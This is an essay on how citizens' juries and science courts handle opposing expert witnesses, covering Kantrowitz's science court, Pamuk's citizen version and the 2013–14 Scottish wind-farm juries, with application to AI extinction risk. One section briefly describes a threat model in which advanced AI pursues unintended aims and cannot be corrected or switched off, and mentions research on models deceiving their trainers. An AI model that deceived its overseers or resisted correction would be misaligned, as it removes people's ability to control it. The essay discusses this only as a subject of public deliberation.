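# Opposing expert witnesses in citizen deliberation, and their use on AI extinction risk

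## Opposing experts before a citizens' panel: the formats and the test they face

A mini-public is a group of ordinary citizens, usually chosen at random, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and report their conclusions. Mini-publics include citizens' juries, which have about 12 to 25 members, and citizens' assemblies, which often have 40 or more. Ned Crosby, an American doctoral student, devised the jury in 1971, and the Canadian province of British Columbia held the first assembly in 2004, on electoral reform. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, lists 733 mini-publics and similar exercises in 34 countries between 1979 and 2023 in *Innovative public participation*. Germany launched or completed 58 in 2025, according to Bürgerrat's *2025 review* (2026).

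*Citizens' Jury*, a guide from the British charity Involve, recommends citizens' juries for controversial questions on which the state of knowledge is itself in dispute. A panel considering such a question will eventually hear two well-qualified people contradict each other, and its members cannot test the claims themselves. Some organisers respond by deliberately having rival experts oppose each other in front of the citizens. They can do this in several ways, which differ considerably in who asks the questions.

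### How a hearing runs

A public authority usually starts by setting a question and promising to respond to the answer. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* advises authorities to have an independent team run the event and to allow at least four full days. Many organisers now recruit citizens by posting 10,000 to 20,000 letters at random. From the people who accept, they then draw a second sample that matches the population on traits such as age and gender.

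Actual panels vary more than the definitions suggest. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* averages the cases the OECD had collected by early 2020. Juries and similar panels averaged 34 members and about four days of meetings, while assemblies averaged 90 members and nearly nineteen days, spread over most of a year. The average jury is bigger than the textbook one partly because Canadian and Australian organisers prefer groups of around 36 to 45.

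Someone must then choose the witnesses. In 2020, the 110 members of Climate Assembly UK advised Parliament on how to reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions. The specialists in charge of content listed the key questions on each topic, worked out what evidence the members would need, and then picked speakers, according to Climate Assembly UK's *Speakers*. A separate advisory panel commented on who should speak, what they should cover and how to word the questions members would answer, according to Climate Assembly UK. All of this happens before the citizens hear any evidence. *Evidence in Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Curato, Farrell and colleagues, 2023) notes a common worry that sponsors and organisers might use expert evidence to manipulate the result. One partial safeguard is to let jurors ask for further witnesses.

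Involve describes a typical timetable for a jury of four to seven days. The jurors spend the first day learning the process and getting an overview of the issue. For the next three or four days they hear witnesses, question them and discuss what they have heard. They then deliberate, normally in private to avoid outside pressure, and decide by consensus or by vote. On the last day they present their findings in public, and a written report follows two or three weeks later. Most juries get only two days because money is limited. The Australian foundation newDemocracy recommends in *What is a Citizens’ Jury?* that a final decision should need an 80% majority, and finds that juries rarely have to vote. The jury's report can record minority views.

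The two main kinds of witness are informants, who explain the state of knowledge without arguing for a conclusion, and advocates, who argue for one position. Climate Assembly UK's *Speaker briefing* told informants to set out the range of views or options without giving their own opinions, and told advocates to give their own opinion or their organisation's, as long as they said nothing factually inaccurate.

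However, a speaker can follow the instructions to informants by listing three views on a topic, and the audience may still not know that nearly everyone in the field holds one of them. Climate Assembly UK did tell informants that they were welcome to indicate where the balance of opinion lay, but only in the guidance on answering questions, and only "if relevant".

### Four ways to let experts disagree

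An invented example helps distinguish the formats. A town council must decide whether to add to the water supply a mineral that hardens children's teeth. Of 100 specialists who have studied the mineral, 85 think the proposed dose is safe, 10 are unsure and 5 think it could damage the kidneys of babies who drink formula made with tap water. The council has convened a jury of twenty residents. A dentist supports adding the mineral, and a toxicologist opposes it.

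With paired advocates, the dentist and the toxicologist (or a team on each side) get equal time to argue opposite positions. The organisers set the motion and the time limit, and the advocates decide everything else, including which questions to address. So the dentist may spend her fifteen minutes on fillings and their cost, and the toxicologist his on kidneys, without either answering the other's main point. This happens in real disputes. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) drew on his earlier comparison of the fights over nuclear power and fluoride in drinking water to complain that opposing experts talk past each other and use rhetoric that obscures the issue.

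Cross-examination means questioning that tests a witness's claims. The opposing side can do it, as in a trial, but in a citizens' jury the jurors often do it themselves, and Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Citizens' jury* makes it a standard step. A juror with a new baby can ask the dentist how much of the mineral a child on formula would swallow in a day. The citizens nominally control the questions, but in practice a facilitator often relays them. At Climate Assembly UK the members chose the questions that mattered most to them, and the lead facilitators put them to the speakers, who had been told to answer briefly. That is a sensible way to take questions from 110 people in an hour, but it makes it hard to press a witness who has dodged one. Jurors also can't ask about a weakness they haven't noticed, and on a technical subject the worst weaknesses may be ones that only a rival expert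 would spot.

In the science court, which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed, scientists hear the opposing experts instead of citizens. The dentist and the toxicologist argue before judges who have scientific training but work outside the field in dispute. Each side submits its factual claims and says which of the other side's claims it accepts. If both agree on how much formula a baby drinks but disagree on what the mineral does to a kidney, they argue only about the kidney, and each may challenge the other's evidence. The two sides supply the questions, which may not concern policy. In *Science Court Experiment*, Kantrowitz (1977) wanted the court to determine what is known and unknown without recommending what anyone should do. The twenty residents do not take part in the questioning. They, or the council, would receive the judges' findings and still have to decide about the water.

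In a joint session, which courts call concurrent evidence, the two experts sit side by side and answer the same questions. The chair controls the questions, though a good chair will take many of them from the jurors and may let the experts question each other. If the chair asks what dose would be unsafe for a three-month-old, the dentist has to give a figure and the toxicologist has to say whether he accepts it. Neither can fill the time with a favourite topic. But a chair who doesn't know the subject may never ask about babies, and then the format has no advantage over two separate talks.

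Organisers can mix these formats. A jury might hear paired advocates in the morning and cross-examine them after lunch, so the result of a real hearing often reflects more than one.

### The claim about AI

In one version of the argument that AI could cause human extinction, companies may build systems that outperform people at nearly everything that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. If such a system pursued aims its makers did not intend, and people could neither correct it nor switch it off, it might kill everyone, deliberately or as a side effect. In another version, people cause the extinction with a weapon that AI helped them build. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation with survivors, so someone can think it much more likely than extinction.

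The town with the mineral can count sick babies in other towns that already add it. Extinction from AI has no precedent from which to estimate a frequency, and nobody can run a trial. The years without an extinction are weak evidence against the forecast, partly because the worry is about systems more capable than any that existed in those years, and partly because nobody would be alive to record an extinction. Researchers can test some steps in the argument, such as whether present models deceive the people who train them. But getting from such a result to everyone's death takes several more judgements, so two researchers can accept the same experiment and still give very different odds.

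This also rules out dividing the work as Climate Assembly UK did. On its opening weekend, informants covered the science and impacts of climate change, while five advocates addressed a set of ethical questions, such as fairness between generations. That is reasonable where the basic facts are fairly settled but the choices are still open. On AI extinction risk, experts disagree mainly about what will happen, so informants would have few agreed facts to report.

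### Cruxes and false balance

A claim is a person's crux if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. If the toxicologist would support the mineral after a good study showed no harm to babies' kidneys, then kidney damage is his crux. But if he believes that no council should medicate people through their taps, and would vote no even if the study showed no harm, then kidney damage is not his crux, even if he talks about it at length. A jury that spent its afternoon on kidney data would then learn little about why he opposes the plan.

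An advocate doesn't have to reveal this, and a skilled one may prefer the argument that most persuades the audience. The science court comes closer than most formats to revealing it. Mazur thought the most important addition to the early design was the step in which the adversaries name the relevant facts they both accept and the ones they dispute. But the list of disputed facts doesn't identify the cruxes, the disputes whose resolution would change someone's conclusion. And because the court excludes policy, the list could never include the toxicologist's objection about consent.

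False balance is a different kind of fault. It means presenting two positions as equally supported when the expert distribution (how many relevant experts hold each view, and how strongly) is uneven. Giving one dentist and one toxicologist fifteen minutes each makes expert opinion look evenly split, when the real figures are 85 and 5.

Choosing witnesses from the extremes can mislead listeners even when each side has the same number, although this isn't strictly false balance. In CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*, the physician Bernard Goldstein observes that opinion on most scientific issues forms a bell curve, and that each side's lawyers look for witnesses at one extreme. Listeners then see two camps far apart, when most of the field is somewhere in the middle and may find both witnesses a little odd.

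Lightbody and Roberts (2019), in *Experts*, point to earlier exercises in which leaving out a perspective weakened the process, though they concede that choosing witnesses gets complicated where there is a consensus and a minority view. Experts in the majority sometimes refuse to take part. In 2005 scientists boycotted Kansas State Board of Education hearings on the teaching of evolution because they feared that attending would lend credibility to the idea of a serious scientific dispute. Jurors may well need to hear from an expert with a minority view, but they also need someone to tell them how many of that expert's colleagues agree.

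### What to ask of each case

The same three questions apply to any hearing or experiment with opposing experts. Did the format bring out the claims that opinion depends on? Did listeners judge those claims better? Did they finish with an accurate picture of how expert opinion is distributed?

To check whether a hearing brought out the experts' cruxes, an observer can ask each expert privately what would change their mind, then see whether it came up in the hearing. Using opposing experts ought to make this more likely. Lightbody and Roberts think that interaction between experts with different views can draw out where they disagree.

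Better judgement is much harder to establish, because researchers need either a question whose answer they know or a second group of listeners who got the same material in another form. A shift of opinion after a debate is not enough, since a jury that followed the evidence and a jury that was misled by a good speaker can produce the same before-and-after poll. Lightbody and Roberts warn that a debate can encourage the belief that the best arguer is right. Researchers have no known answer to check against for AI extinction, so evidence of better judgement has to come from other subjects, or from narrower tests such as whether listeners notice an unsupported claim.

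The jurors' picture of how expert opinion is distributed is the easiest to test, at least where a decent survey of experts exists. The organisers ask each juror how many experts in a hundred hold each view and compare the answers with the survey. But somebody has to decide who counts as an expert. For the mineral, the experts are probably kidney specialists, toxicologists and dentists. For AI extinction, they might be the engineers who build the systems, professional forecasters, or people who have spent years on the risk, and these groups may not agree.

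A format can pass one part of the test and fail another. Suppose the water jury hears the two advocates and questions them hard. By evening, all twenty jurors can explain that the case depends on whether a baby's kidneys can clear the mineral, and that the toxicologist would change sides if a study showed they could. But they guess that about half of specialists share his worry. A single informant might have produced the reverse, with all twenty jurors correctly writing down the split among specialists as 85, 10 and 5, but none able to say what the five are afraid of. A jury could also know both things and still side with the toxicologist because he was more entertaining.

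## The science court, from 1967 to its citizen-jury version

Governments usually take disputed scientific questions to committees, which handle disagreement badly. In 1801 the French government asked a group of engineers to choose between two tunnel plans for a canal northeast of Paris. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science*, they decided they weren't qualified to make the final choice and submitted conflicting majority and minority opinions. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, the political scientist Zeynep Pamuk describes a different norm on American committees of the 1970s and 1980s, where scientists argued in private and then presented a united front to the public.

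In 1967, Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a science court in which opposing experts would argue in public. The White House backed the plan within a decade, but nobody ever held a full science court.

### Kantrowitz, Mazur and the task force

Kantrowitz described his plan to Congress in 1967, then published it in *Science* as "Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment". According to Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, he was concerned with what he called mixed decisions, in which a government has to combine new science with moral or political choices, often before scientists have reached a consensus. Kantrowitz distrusted advisory committees for these decisions because their members often had preconceived ideas and were not publicly accountable. He wanted to separate the scientific part of the decision from the rest, stop the same people from acting as both advocate and judge, and publish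 the findings. The article attracted little debate. In 1975 he published a much more court-like version, in which advocates could cross-examine each other and a group of distinguished people would devote themselves to judging.

By then the sociologist Allan Mazur had independently reached almost the same design. In 1973 he proposed that disagreeing experts should confront each other before technically competent judges from outside their field. The judges might find that one or both sides were wrong, or that the dispute rested on an ambiguity in the evidence, in which case they would say whether more research could reduce it. In 1974 Mazur and W. Henry Lambright, a colleague at Syracuse University, circulated a modest proposal to test the procedure. The physicist Hans Bethe put Mazur in touch with Kantrowitz, and Mazur acknowledged that Kantrowitz had the idea first. The two differed mainly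 in confidence. Kantrowitz was sure the court would work, while Mazur wanted an experiment and had no firm view on whether a permanent court was worth having.

Kantrowitz was also much better connected. He persuaded President Ford's administration to set up a task force, which he chaired, and got Mazur a seat on it. The task force published an interim report in *Science* in August 1976, and the next month some 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, to argue about it. The anthropologist Margaret Mead came as the plan's best-known critic, but Mazur recalls that she and Kantrowitz charmed each other and she ended up endorsing a trial.

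### The 1976 procedure, step by step

The task force left many details for experiments to settle, but Jurs and Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*, describe enough of its plan to reconstruct the outline:

1. Interested groups propose cases to the court. A suitable case is a factual dispute that bears on a public decision. The task force wanted the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, to pay for the first one.
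2. The court chooses an advocate for each side, called a case manager, much as an agency chooses a contractor.
3. Scientific agencies work together to choose established experts from neighbouring fields as judges, leaving out anyone with a known bias. A referee, who is a scientist with a lawyer to advise him, keeps order.
4. Each case manager submits a list of factual claims, and the judges check it for hidden value judgements.
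5. Once each case manager has said which of the other side's claims he accepts, the two sides argue about the rest in public, with cross-examination.
6. The judges publish a report. It lists the agreed claims and gives the judges' finding on each disputed one, or says that nobody knows enough to make a finding. It may also suggest research that would help.

For the town with the mineral, such a report might say that both sides agree on how much of it a formula-fed baby swallows in a day, that the toxicologist's animal data do not support his claim of harm at that dose, and that nobody has followed enough babies to rule out a smaller effect. The council would learn much more from this than from two speeches, but it would still have to make the decision itself.

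"We have no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth," the task force's members wrote, in a passage that Field quotes. They hoped the judges could give officials a defensible technical basis for decisions that could not wait.

The science court's inventors excluded policy partly to limit scientists' power, though critics would call the exclusion a power grab by scientists. Mazur argued that a physicist who knows how many cancers a dose of radiation will cause has no special standing to say how many a society should accept in exchange for its electricity. Field makes the same argument using Pascal's definition of tyranny, the extension of authority beyond competence. Kantrowitz complained that both scientists and politicians used technical claims as cover for other motives, and the rule was also meant to make this harder by having those claims examined separately from policy.

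### The attempt in Minnesota

In January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations endorsed a trial of the science court, and the National Science Foundation seemed ready to pay for one. A possible case soon came up in Minnesota, where farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line that utilities wanted to run through their land in the west of the state. The state's new governor suggested a science court. According to Jurs, a preliminary grant paid for a mediator, who opened negotiations between the two sides but never got them to agree to a full court. The attempt was over by the spring of 1978.

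According to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024), the farmers refused because the court would consider only facts and only scientists would judge, which they saw as a ploy to give power to unelected experts. The article is a second-hand report of Pamuk's research, and it wrongly says that Minnesota put the court into practice in 1976. But the explanation is plausible. A farmer who objects to losing part of a field to a power line that serves other people has little to gain from a hearing confined to science. The line's health effects would not be his crux, in the sense used earlier, because he could win every point about them and still lose the land, and losing every point would leave him just as opposed.

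Critics said Minnesota proved that the idea could never work. Proponents blamed the timing, since the dispute was already far advanced when the governor stepped in, and Kantrowitz objected that nobody had used the procedure, only threatened to. He is right that a hearing that never took place is no evidence about how well hearings clarify facts, but the failure to hold one is fairly good evidence of a different weakness. A science court cannot summon anyone, so both sides must agree in advance on what the dispute is about, and in Minnesota that question may have been a large part of the dispute.

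Experiments in *Redesigning the Science Court* (Sevier, 2014) point to a similar explanation. Sevier, a legal scholar, argues that people support a tribunal when they think it decides accurately and when they feel it gives them a voice, and that the earlier designs may have pursued accuracy at the expense of voice. He designed a court for lawsuits in which both the parties and the tribunal ask questions, and found that litigants preferred it to other proposals for handling scientific evidence. He measured how accurate and legitimate the court seemed to them, so his results are better evidence of why people refuse a science court than of whether one would get the science right.

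Jurs reports two successes cited by Kantrowitz, the plan's chief advocate. In one, the threat of a science court led the parties in a dispute about routine breast X-rays for women under 50 to negotiate, and professional societies then changed their official advice. In the other, the forerunner of the US Department of Energy used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. The fusion case is perhaps more telling, because a single agency was in charge and presumably wanted to know the answer.

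The national experiment had meanwhile lost its sponsor. Both presidential candidates endorsed the principle in 1976, but after Jimmy Carter defeated Ford, Carter's administration dropped the matter without comment. Kantrowitz later said that campaigns would readily promise a science court, but elected officials did not want an institution that limited their freedom to state the facts as they liked.

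### What happened in the small trials

Mazur and Kantrowitz went on to run small versions at universities. Mazur refereed a dispute over whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage lines in New York State were dangerous. He found that the leading scientists on the two sides had testified at the same regulatory hearings without communicating directly about their disagreements. Two of them, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, thought the fields were hazardous and gave him a list of factual claims. He sent it to their opponents, who replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino revised the list, and the opponents generally thought the new version was a much better statement of the dispute. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that he had isolated the factual issues, so this trial covered little beyond the exchange of written claims and had no judges or cross-examination.

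Kantrowitz's hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth went further. They dealt with illness from chemicals that had leaked at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, and with whether the "Star Wars" missile defence system was feasible. Participants behaved as they would in a college seminar, except that they could not discuss policy. Students, professors and members of the public watched, and most apparently found the hearings educational.

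Mazur learned from these trials that opponents usually misunderstood each other's positions. Once they had to compare claims point by point, some disagreements disappeared when one side reworded a statement to be less extreme or more specific, and only a few scientific questions remained. He came to see the two lists, one of agreed facts and one of disputed facts, as the most useful product of the exercise.

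The few remaining disputes always turned out to be unresolvable, usually because nobody had suitable data. He concluded, to his surprise, that judges serve little purpose if they nearly always have to report that nobody knows, and that it would be better to replace them with a referee who helps the two sides write the lists. Field is less sure, because the side that benefits from the status quo has little reason to bargain unless it might lose something. A third party with the power to declare that side's facts inadequate may be what gets it to take part at all.

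Mazur's experience supports that worry. In every trial one side was eager and the other needed prodding, and the eager side was always losing the policy fight. He concluded that these controversies are mainly political and only secondarily about scientific knowledge, if they are about it at all. Nobody in Mazur's account asked the experts which of the disputed claims were their cruxes, though that question would have been easy to add.

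These are also the recollections of a man who helped invent the procedure and refereed one of the trials. He doesn't report any test of what the audiences learned, or any comparison with an ordinary pair of lectures. In 1993 he concluded that we still did not know whether a science court would work as intended, and that it belonged in universities for the time being.

His finding about missing data applies to AI extinction risk. The engineer Eric Drexler recommended hearings that followed Kantrowitz's model in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about the promise and dangers of nanotechnology and advanced AI. Judges in such a hearing could rule on the steps of the argument that researchers can already test, but they would almost certainly have to report that no finding is possible on extinction itself. The lists might still be useful, because if one researcher puts the chance of extinction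 at 1% and another at 50%, a citizen would learn a lot from seeing which steps of the argument they both accept.

### The objections

Critics argued even before the Leesburg meeting that nobody can separate facts from values. Jurs traces the objection to a letter that Earl Callen wrote to *Science* in September 1976. Barry Casper then made it more precise by arguing that somebody has to choose which questions are significant, and that this choice generally depends on politics and values. He added that separating facts from values would be undesirable even if it were possible, because political and value considerations make the facts important.

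Mazur calls this a red herring. He grants that all human discourse involves some evaluation. He wanted to remove the blatant policy preferences that lead a project's supporters and opponents to come up with different facts, and found this easy to do in practice. People could discuss whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made the neighbours ill without agreeing on what should happen to the residents or to the chemical industry.

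That is a good answer to anyone who thinks factual questions can't be worded neutrally, but it doesn't settle how much evidence should count as a yes. Suppose a study finds somewhat more illness near the canal than one would expect by chance. A judge who mainly fears a false alarm may call the claim unproven, and one who mainly fears missing a real danger may call it probable, though they agree on every number. Field cites a US Supreme Court decision that leaves this choice to regulators. They may make cautious assumptions about what causes cancer, and so risk overprotecting people, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supports the assumptions. A science court could state its standard of proof openly, or report the strength of the evidence without a verdict, but somebody would still have to pick the standard. In *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy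 Decisions*, the philosopher Carl Cranor (1993) concludes that science courts' potential to help regulate substances that cause cancer is, on balance, not high.

Casper's remark about choosing the questions also leads to the complaint that whoever frames the issue decides the result. If a court asks only whether a power line's fields cause disease, the utilities could win on every claim without anyone asking whether the region needs the line. The task force's partial answer was that interested groups would propose the cases, each side would write its own list of claims, and the other side could challenge the wording, which worked well in the New York trial. But the ban on policy claims, though it applies to both sides, hurts the side whose case is mostly about values more, and in Minnesota that may well have been the farmers.

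Other critics disliked the adversarial format itself. They said that advocates try to win, and that a procedure can be fair to both advocates without being accurate. The legal scholar Abraham Sofaer thought the format "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth. It can also be very slow. Field recalls a trial-type hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts, which lasted more than ten years and produced over 7,700 pages of transcript.

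To guard against a clever speaker, Kantrowitz wanted judges from neighbouring scientific fields, who should be able to tell a good argument from a well-delivered one and have less stake in the outcome than people inside the field. One critic, Richard Talbott, thought this was impossible because anyone competent to follow the technical issues would already have firm views on them. That seems too strong, since a kidney specialist can follow a dispute about tooth enamel without having taken a side in it. Martin (1977), in *The Proposed "Science Court"*, compares how science and the law look for truth and favours Kantrowitz's model with some refinements. But this safeguard depends entirely on the judges having scientific training, so a designer who replaces them with citizens needs a different one. Whether lay listeners can resist a persuasive but mistaken expert is a question for experiments.

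The angriest critics feared that a verdict would carry more authority than the science justified. The biologist Barry Commoner called the plan a serious attempt to bring authoritarianism back into science, and others mentioned Galileo's trial and Orwell's *1984*. More practical critics asked how a little-known scientist could challenge the rulings of a supreme court of science, or whether researchers with minority views would lose their funding. Kantrowitz replied that any finding would stand only until new evidence arrived, and that the court would make no recommendations. That answers the objection as far as the report's text goes, but the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin worried that people would still take the findings as definitive and lose the qualifications. The name "science court", which a journalist made up in 1976, can't have helped. Kantrowitz never cared for it, and Mazur thinks it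 got them into trouble almost from the start.

In Jurs's account, none of these critics dwelt on false balance, the impression that two sides have similar expert support when they don't. The court hears one case manager for each side, however experts are divided, and doesn't count how many hold each view. The judges correct that impression if they report that one side's claims are unsupported, but if they report that nobody knows the answer, the two sides still look equal to readers. The same risk arose decades later with plans for a "red team" to challenge mainstream climate science.

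### Pamuk's version, with citizens as judges

In *Politics and Expertise* (2022), Zeynep Pamuk keeps the science court's confrontation between rival scientists because she thinks it exposes the uncertainty and weak points of each view to a public audience. She rejects most of the rest of the original court, which she considers elitist, including the strict division between facts and values on which Kantrowitz built it.

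Her reason goes further than Casper's. In her doctoral dissertation, *Examining the Experts* (2017), she argues that scientists' values, assumptions and purposes shape the knowledge they produce before anyone asks them for advice. If so, a panel of scientists examining "only the facts" will overlook some of the choices that most need examining, perhaps because the panelists would have made the same ones.

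She explained the format to Undark. The court takes a policy question with two clear sides, such as whether to impose a strict or a looser lockdown during an epidemic. Scientists defend each side and question each other to bring out how uncertain their views are and what evidence they rest on. A randomly selected jury of citizens listens, brings its own political beliefs, and chooses one of the two positions. The government doesn't have to follow the jury's choice. Citizens also have a say in what comes before the court, through a system of petitions and yes-or-no questions described in LSE's *Politics and Expertise* (2022), a review of her book.

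Pamuk's main example is the American advice on masks in early 2020. Senior officials all said that masks did not help, although scientists were debating the evidence among themselves. When the officials reversed their advice in April, many people no longer trusted them. A public hearing in March would have let people hear that some scientists thought masks probably worked and that others were unsure. People might then have seen the reversal as one side winning an argument they already knew about. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody can check it.

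Her design addresses the Minnesota farmers' objections fairly directly. Ordinary people judge, and a farmer may say he doesn't want the line, whether or not its fields harm anyone's health. The petitions take some of the power to frame the issue away from officials. And a jury's advice is less likely than that of a panel of eminent scientists to be taken as settling the science.

But her jurors have no scientific training, so she gives up Kantrowitz's protection against being swayed by the better debater and has to rely on the rival scientists to expose each other's mistakes. She agrees that a court like hers would need a more scientifically literate public, though jurors would not need to become experts. Issues in Science and Technology raises two more problems: jurors arrive with preconceptions, and legislators are free to ignore their verdict. The second problem comes from making the verdict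 advisory, and most citizens' assemblies face it too.

Officials also learn little about a jury's reasons from its choice between two policies. Ten jurors might vote for a strict lockdown because they believe the forecasts of deaths, and five more because they distrust the forecasts and want to be safe. Kantrowitz's judges would have had to say which factual claims they accepted, and Pamuk's jurors could do the same if asked. The scientists could also draw up a list of agreed and disputed claims before the hearing, which would fit into her format without bringing back the ban on policy.

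When the interviewer suggested that people who see scientists disagree may stop listening to them, Pamuk accepted the risk but replied that an audience also sees how far the disagreement extends. It would notice, for instance, that no scientist on either side was calling vaccines ineffective. That works only if the organisers invite scientists from the range of views that the field takes seriously. On a yes-or-no question, they need someone for each side. If the question were whether to withdraw a vaccine, they would have to find a scientist who wanted it withdrawn, and the audience would see a much wider disagreement than exists in the field.

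## Advocate witnesses in the Scottish wind-farm juries

Between October 2013 and February 2014, three Scottish towns each hosted a citizens' jury on onshore wind farms. Each jury heard two witnesses who supported wind power and two who opposed it. The juries were a research project and had no say in any planning decision. Researchers studied them unusually closely. Observers took notes throughout, each juror filled in four questionnaires, and all seven people who testified gave interviews afterwards. *Involving communities in deliberation* (Roberts and Escobar, 2015) describes the juries session by session, and *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on the witnesses.

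### The towns, the question and the witnesses

Coldstream had no wind farm nearby and none planned, Helensburgh had a disputed proposal, and Aberfeldy already had a large wind farm nearby. The polling company Ipsos MORI recruited jurors on doorsteps and in the street without telling them the topic. Of the 49 who started, 47 finished, with 15 in Coldstream, 14 in Helensburgh and 18 in Aberfeldy. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, and had to say which principles should guide decisions about wind farms and why.

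An advisory board of two supporters of wind power, two opponents and two neutral members took three weeks of emails to agree on how to word the question. The organisers had planned for informants to cover energy in general and then wind energy, with paired advocates only in the last session, on wind farms. The two opponents, both from the campaign group Scotland Against Spin, doubted that a single witness could explain wind energy impartially. The organisers accepted the objection, so advocates also argued over matters an informant might have explained, such as how efficient wind power is.

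The juries heard all the testimony on the first Saturday. A science communicator from the University of Edinburgh opened with a 14-minute introduction to energy and climate change. After lunch, a representative of the trade body RenewableUK argued for wind energy, and a University of Edinburgh professor argued against it. One professor spoke in Coldstream and another in the other two towns, and both were known for their work in other fields of science. In the last session, a campaigner from Scotland Against Spin opposed wind farms. His opponent in Coldstream was an entrepreneur who helped communities to own their wind farms, and in the other towns it was a spokesman for another trade body, Scottish Renewables. Each witness spoke for 10 to 15 minutes, and a coin toss decided which advocate went first.

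After each session's talks, the jurors split into two groups. Everyone wrote questions on cards, and each group merged similar ones and voted with sticky dots on which to ask. A juror from each group then put the chosen questions to the witnesses, about ten per session, and others could follow up. This gave the jurors more control over the questioning than the members of Climate Assembly UK had. For example, when the RenewableUK witness told the Coldstream jury that wind farms bring construction jobs, one juror pointed out that such jobs are short-lived, and another asked whether outside specialists would get them. He conceded that the industry had done this badly in the past.

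However, answers lasted only one to three minutes, and opposing witnesses who were asked the same question didn't always discuss the same thing. An Aberfeldy juror asked whether living near a turbine was a health risk. The professor replied that 20% of people within two kilometres complained about their health, mostly about poor sleep. His opponent talked about fires, faulty blades and small turbines falling over. The professor said he disagreed, which made the jurors laugh, but the exchange didn't help them judge whether turbines keep people awake.

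Each jury had about 30 questions left over, which the organisers asked the witnesses to answer in writing before the second Saturday. On average, the opponents of wind power answered 87% of them and the supporters 62%. The opponents' answers were generally fuller and more emotive. The jurors therefore received more material from the opponents, even though the two sides had equal speaking time on the day.

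### Recruiting opponents

The organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses. Two-thirds of the candidates declined because of other commitments, and half of those mentioned family or caring duties. This doesn't look like the scientists' boycott in Kansas, though lack of time may have been a polite excuse for some. The organisers could pay only travel expenses and wanted each witness in three towns, and the witnesses would have no chance to influence a real decision. The organisers invited several women, but none could attend.

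Witnesses opposed to wind farms were especially hard to find, so one of the advisory board's members from Scotland Against Spin testified. This was awkward, because an important wind industry body had already complained that it had no seat on the board. The organisers had replied that industry people would appear as witnesses, but they did not then expect the board's wind-farm opponents to testify too. The opponents now had someone testifying for them who had also helped to set the question and choose the witnesses. Roberts and Escobar accept that leaving the industry off the board was a mistake.

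A public hearing on AI extinction risk could easily have the same problem. The people most willing to give up several days without pay are likely to be those who already campaign on the subject, and they may not be typical of the experts on their side.

### How the witnesses understood their role

The organisers asked the opening witness to explain the context as a teacher might, and the others to give evidence, stories and arguments from their own point of view. In the interviews, though, at least three of the seven witnesses described their role as educating the jurors. Two would have liked a format closer to a classroom, and four doubted that the jurors could learn much in a day. Several had not expected the event to be so adversarial, despite the briefing.

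The advocates also did work that would normally fall to an informant. In the wind energy session, the RenewableUK witness used some of his time to explain terms such as "base load", the minimum demand that a power system must always meet. His opponent could rely on these explanations and spend more of his own time attacking. In Coldstream, another supporter of wind farms also had to explain planning policy. The organisers noticed and asked the opening witness to cover policy at the later juries.

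Jurors found the informant's overview helpful, but some jurors and other witnesses questioned his neutrality. One of them complained that nobody was there to cross-examine him.

All the witnesses Roberts and colleagues interviewed disliked the pro-and-con format. Most thought it too simple for an issue with more than two sides, and three thought it a poor way to learn. They also distrusted one another. Each considered their own evidence sound and the others' weak. Some thought the trade bodies would never depart from the industry line, while others called the academics "loose cannons" who answered to nobody. In the first interviews, only two of the seven said they would take part in such a project again.

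It's hard to know how much of this to blame on the format, since people who had campaigned against each other for years would probably have distrusted each other anyway. But witnesses on both sides also complained that the alternatives to wind got too little attention, and this complaint deserves more weight because it served neither side. A supporter of wind power said that nobody can debate whether wind is good without discussing the alternatives, and an opponent wanted more attention to nuclear energy. For at least some of them, then, the main disagreement may have been over how wind compares with other sources of power, which the agreed question did not ask about. The jurors seem to have worked this out for themselves. They kept asking about hydroelectric, tidal and nuclear power, and all three juries included the mix of energy sources in their principles. When an Aberfeldy juror asked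 the campaigner which renewable source he did favour, he called it a trick question. His answer showed that he preferred hydroelectric power, thought there was too little of it, and objected to wind mainly because it was unreliable, but nobody asked what evidence would change his mind.

### What the jurors made of contradictory claims

Jurors enjoyed the debates, but by the last session they were tired and increasingly puzzled. In Coldstream they asked how experts could hold such opposing views, and how an ordinary person was supposed to decide. In Aberfeldy they asked why two witnesses had given different figures for tourism. One Coldstream juror preferred hearing different views to being told what was right, but another replied that the subject became more complicated with every expert.

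The jurors had little help judging the witnesses' evidence. Observers thought some of the data and sources were questionable, and nobody had checked them in advance. The organisers had asked to see the slides, but no witness sent any. Roberts and Escobar recommend teaching jurors how to assess evidence before they hear any, and having the advisory board vet what witnesses present. Vetting would have been hard to do fairly here, because one board member was also a witness. Roberts and colleagues also suggest streaming the testimony so that outside experts can catch mistakes.

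Many jurors responded by asking for better evidence, and a large share of the principles they wrote concerned what kind of evidence planners should use and how planners should interpret it. That was a sensible answer to the question the jurors had been set, but it also suggests that the advocates left many of the factual disputes unresolved.

Jurors' questionnaire scores on true-or-false statements about climate change and energy rose over the two days. But the statements covered general knowledge, and no comparison group heard the same material from informants, so the result can't show that opposing advocates helped. The quiz also couldn't show whether jurors knew how specialists were divided. Jurors saw two advocates on each side, and at most juries two of the four came from trade bodies, so the line-up was no guide to what energy researchers think.

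### How opinions moved

Jurors in Coldstream and Aberfeldy began with largely positive views of wind energy's impact and ended with moderately positive ones, while those in Helensburgh turned strongly against wind farms. Some individual jurors became more favorable and others less, and the day of testimony changed views more than the later discussion did.

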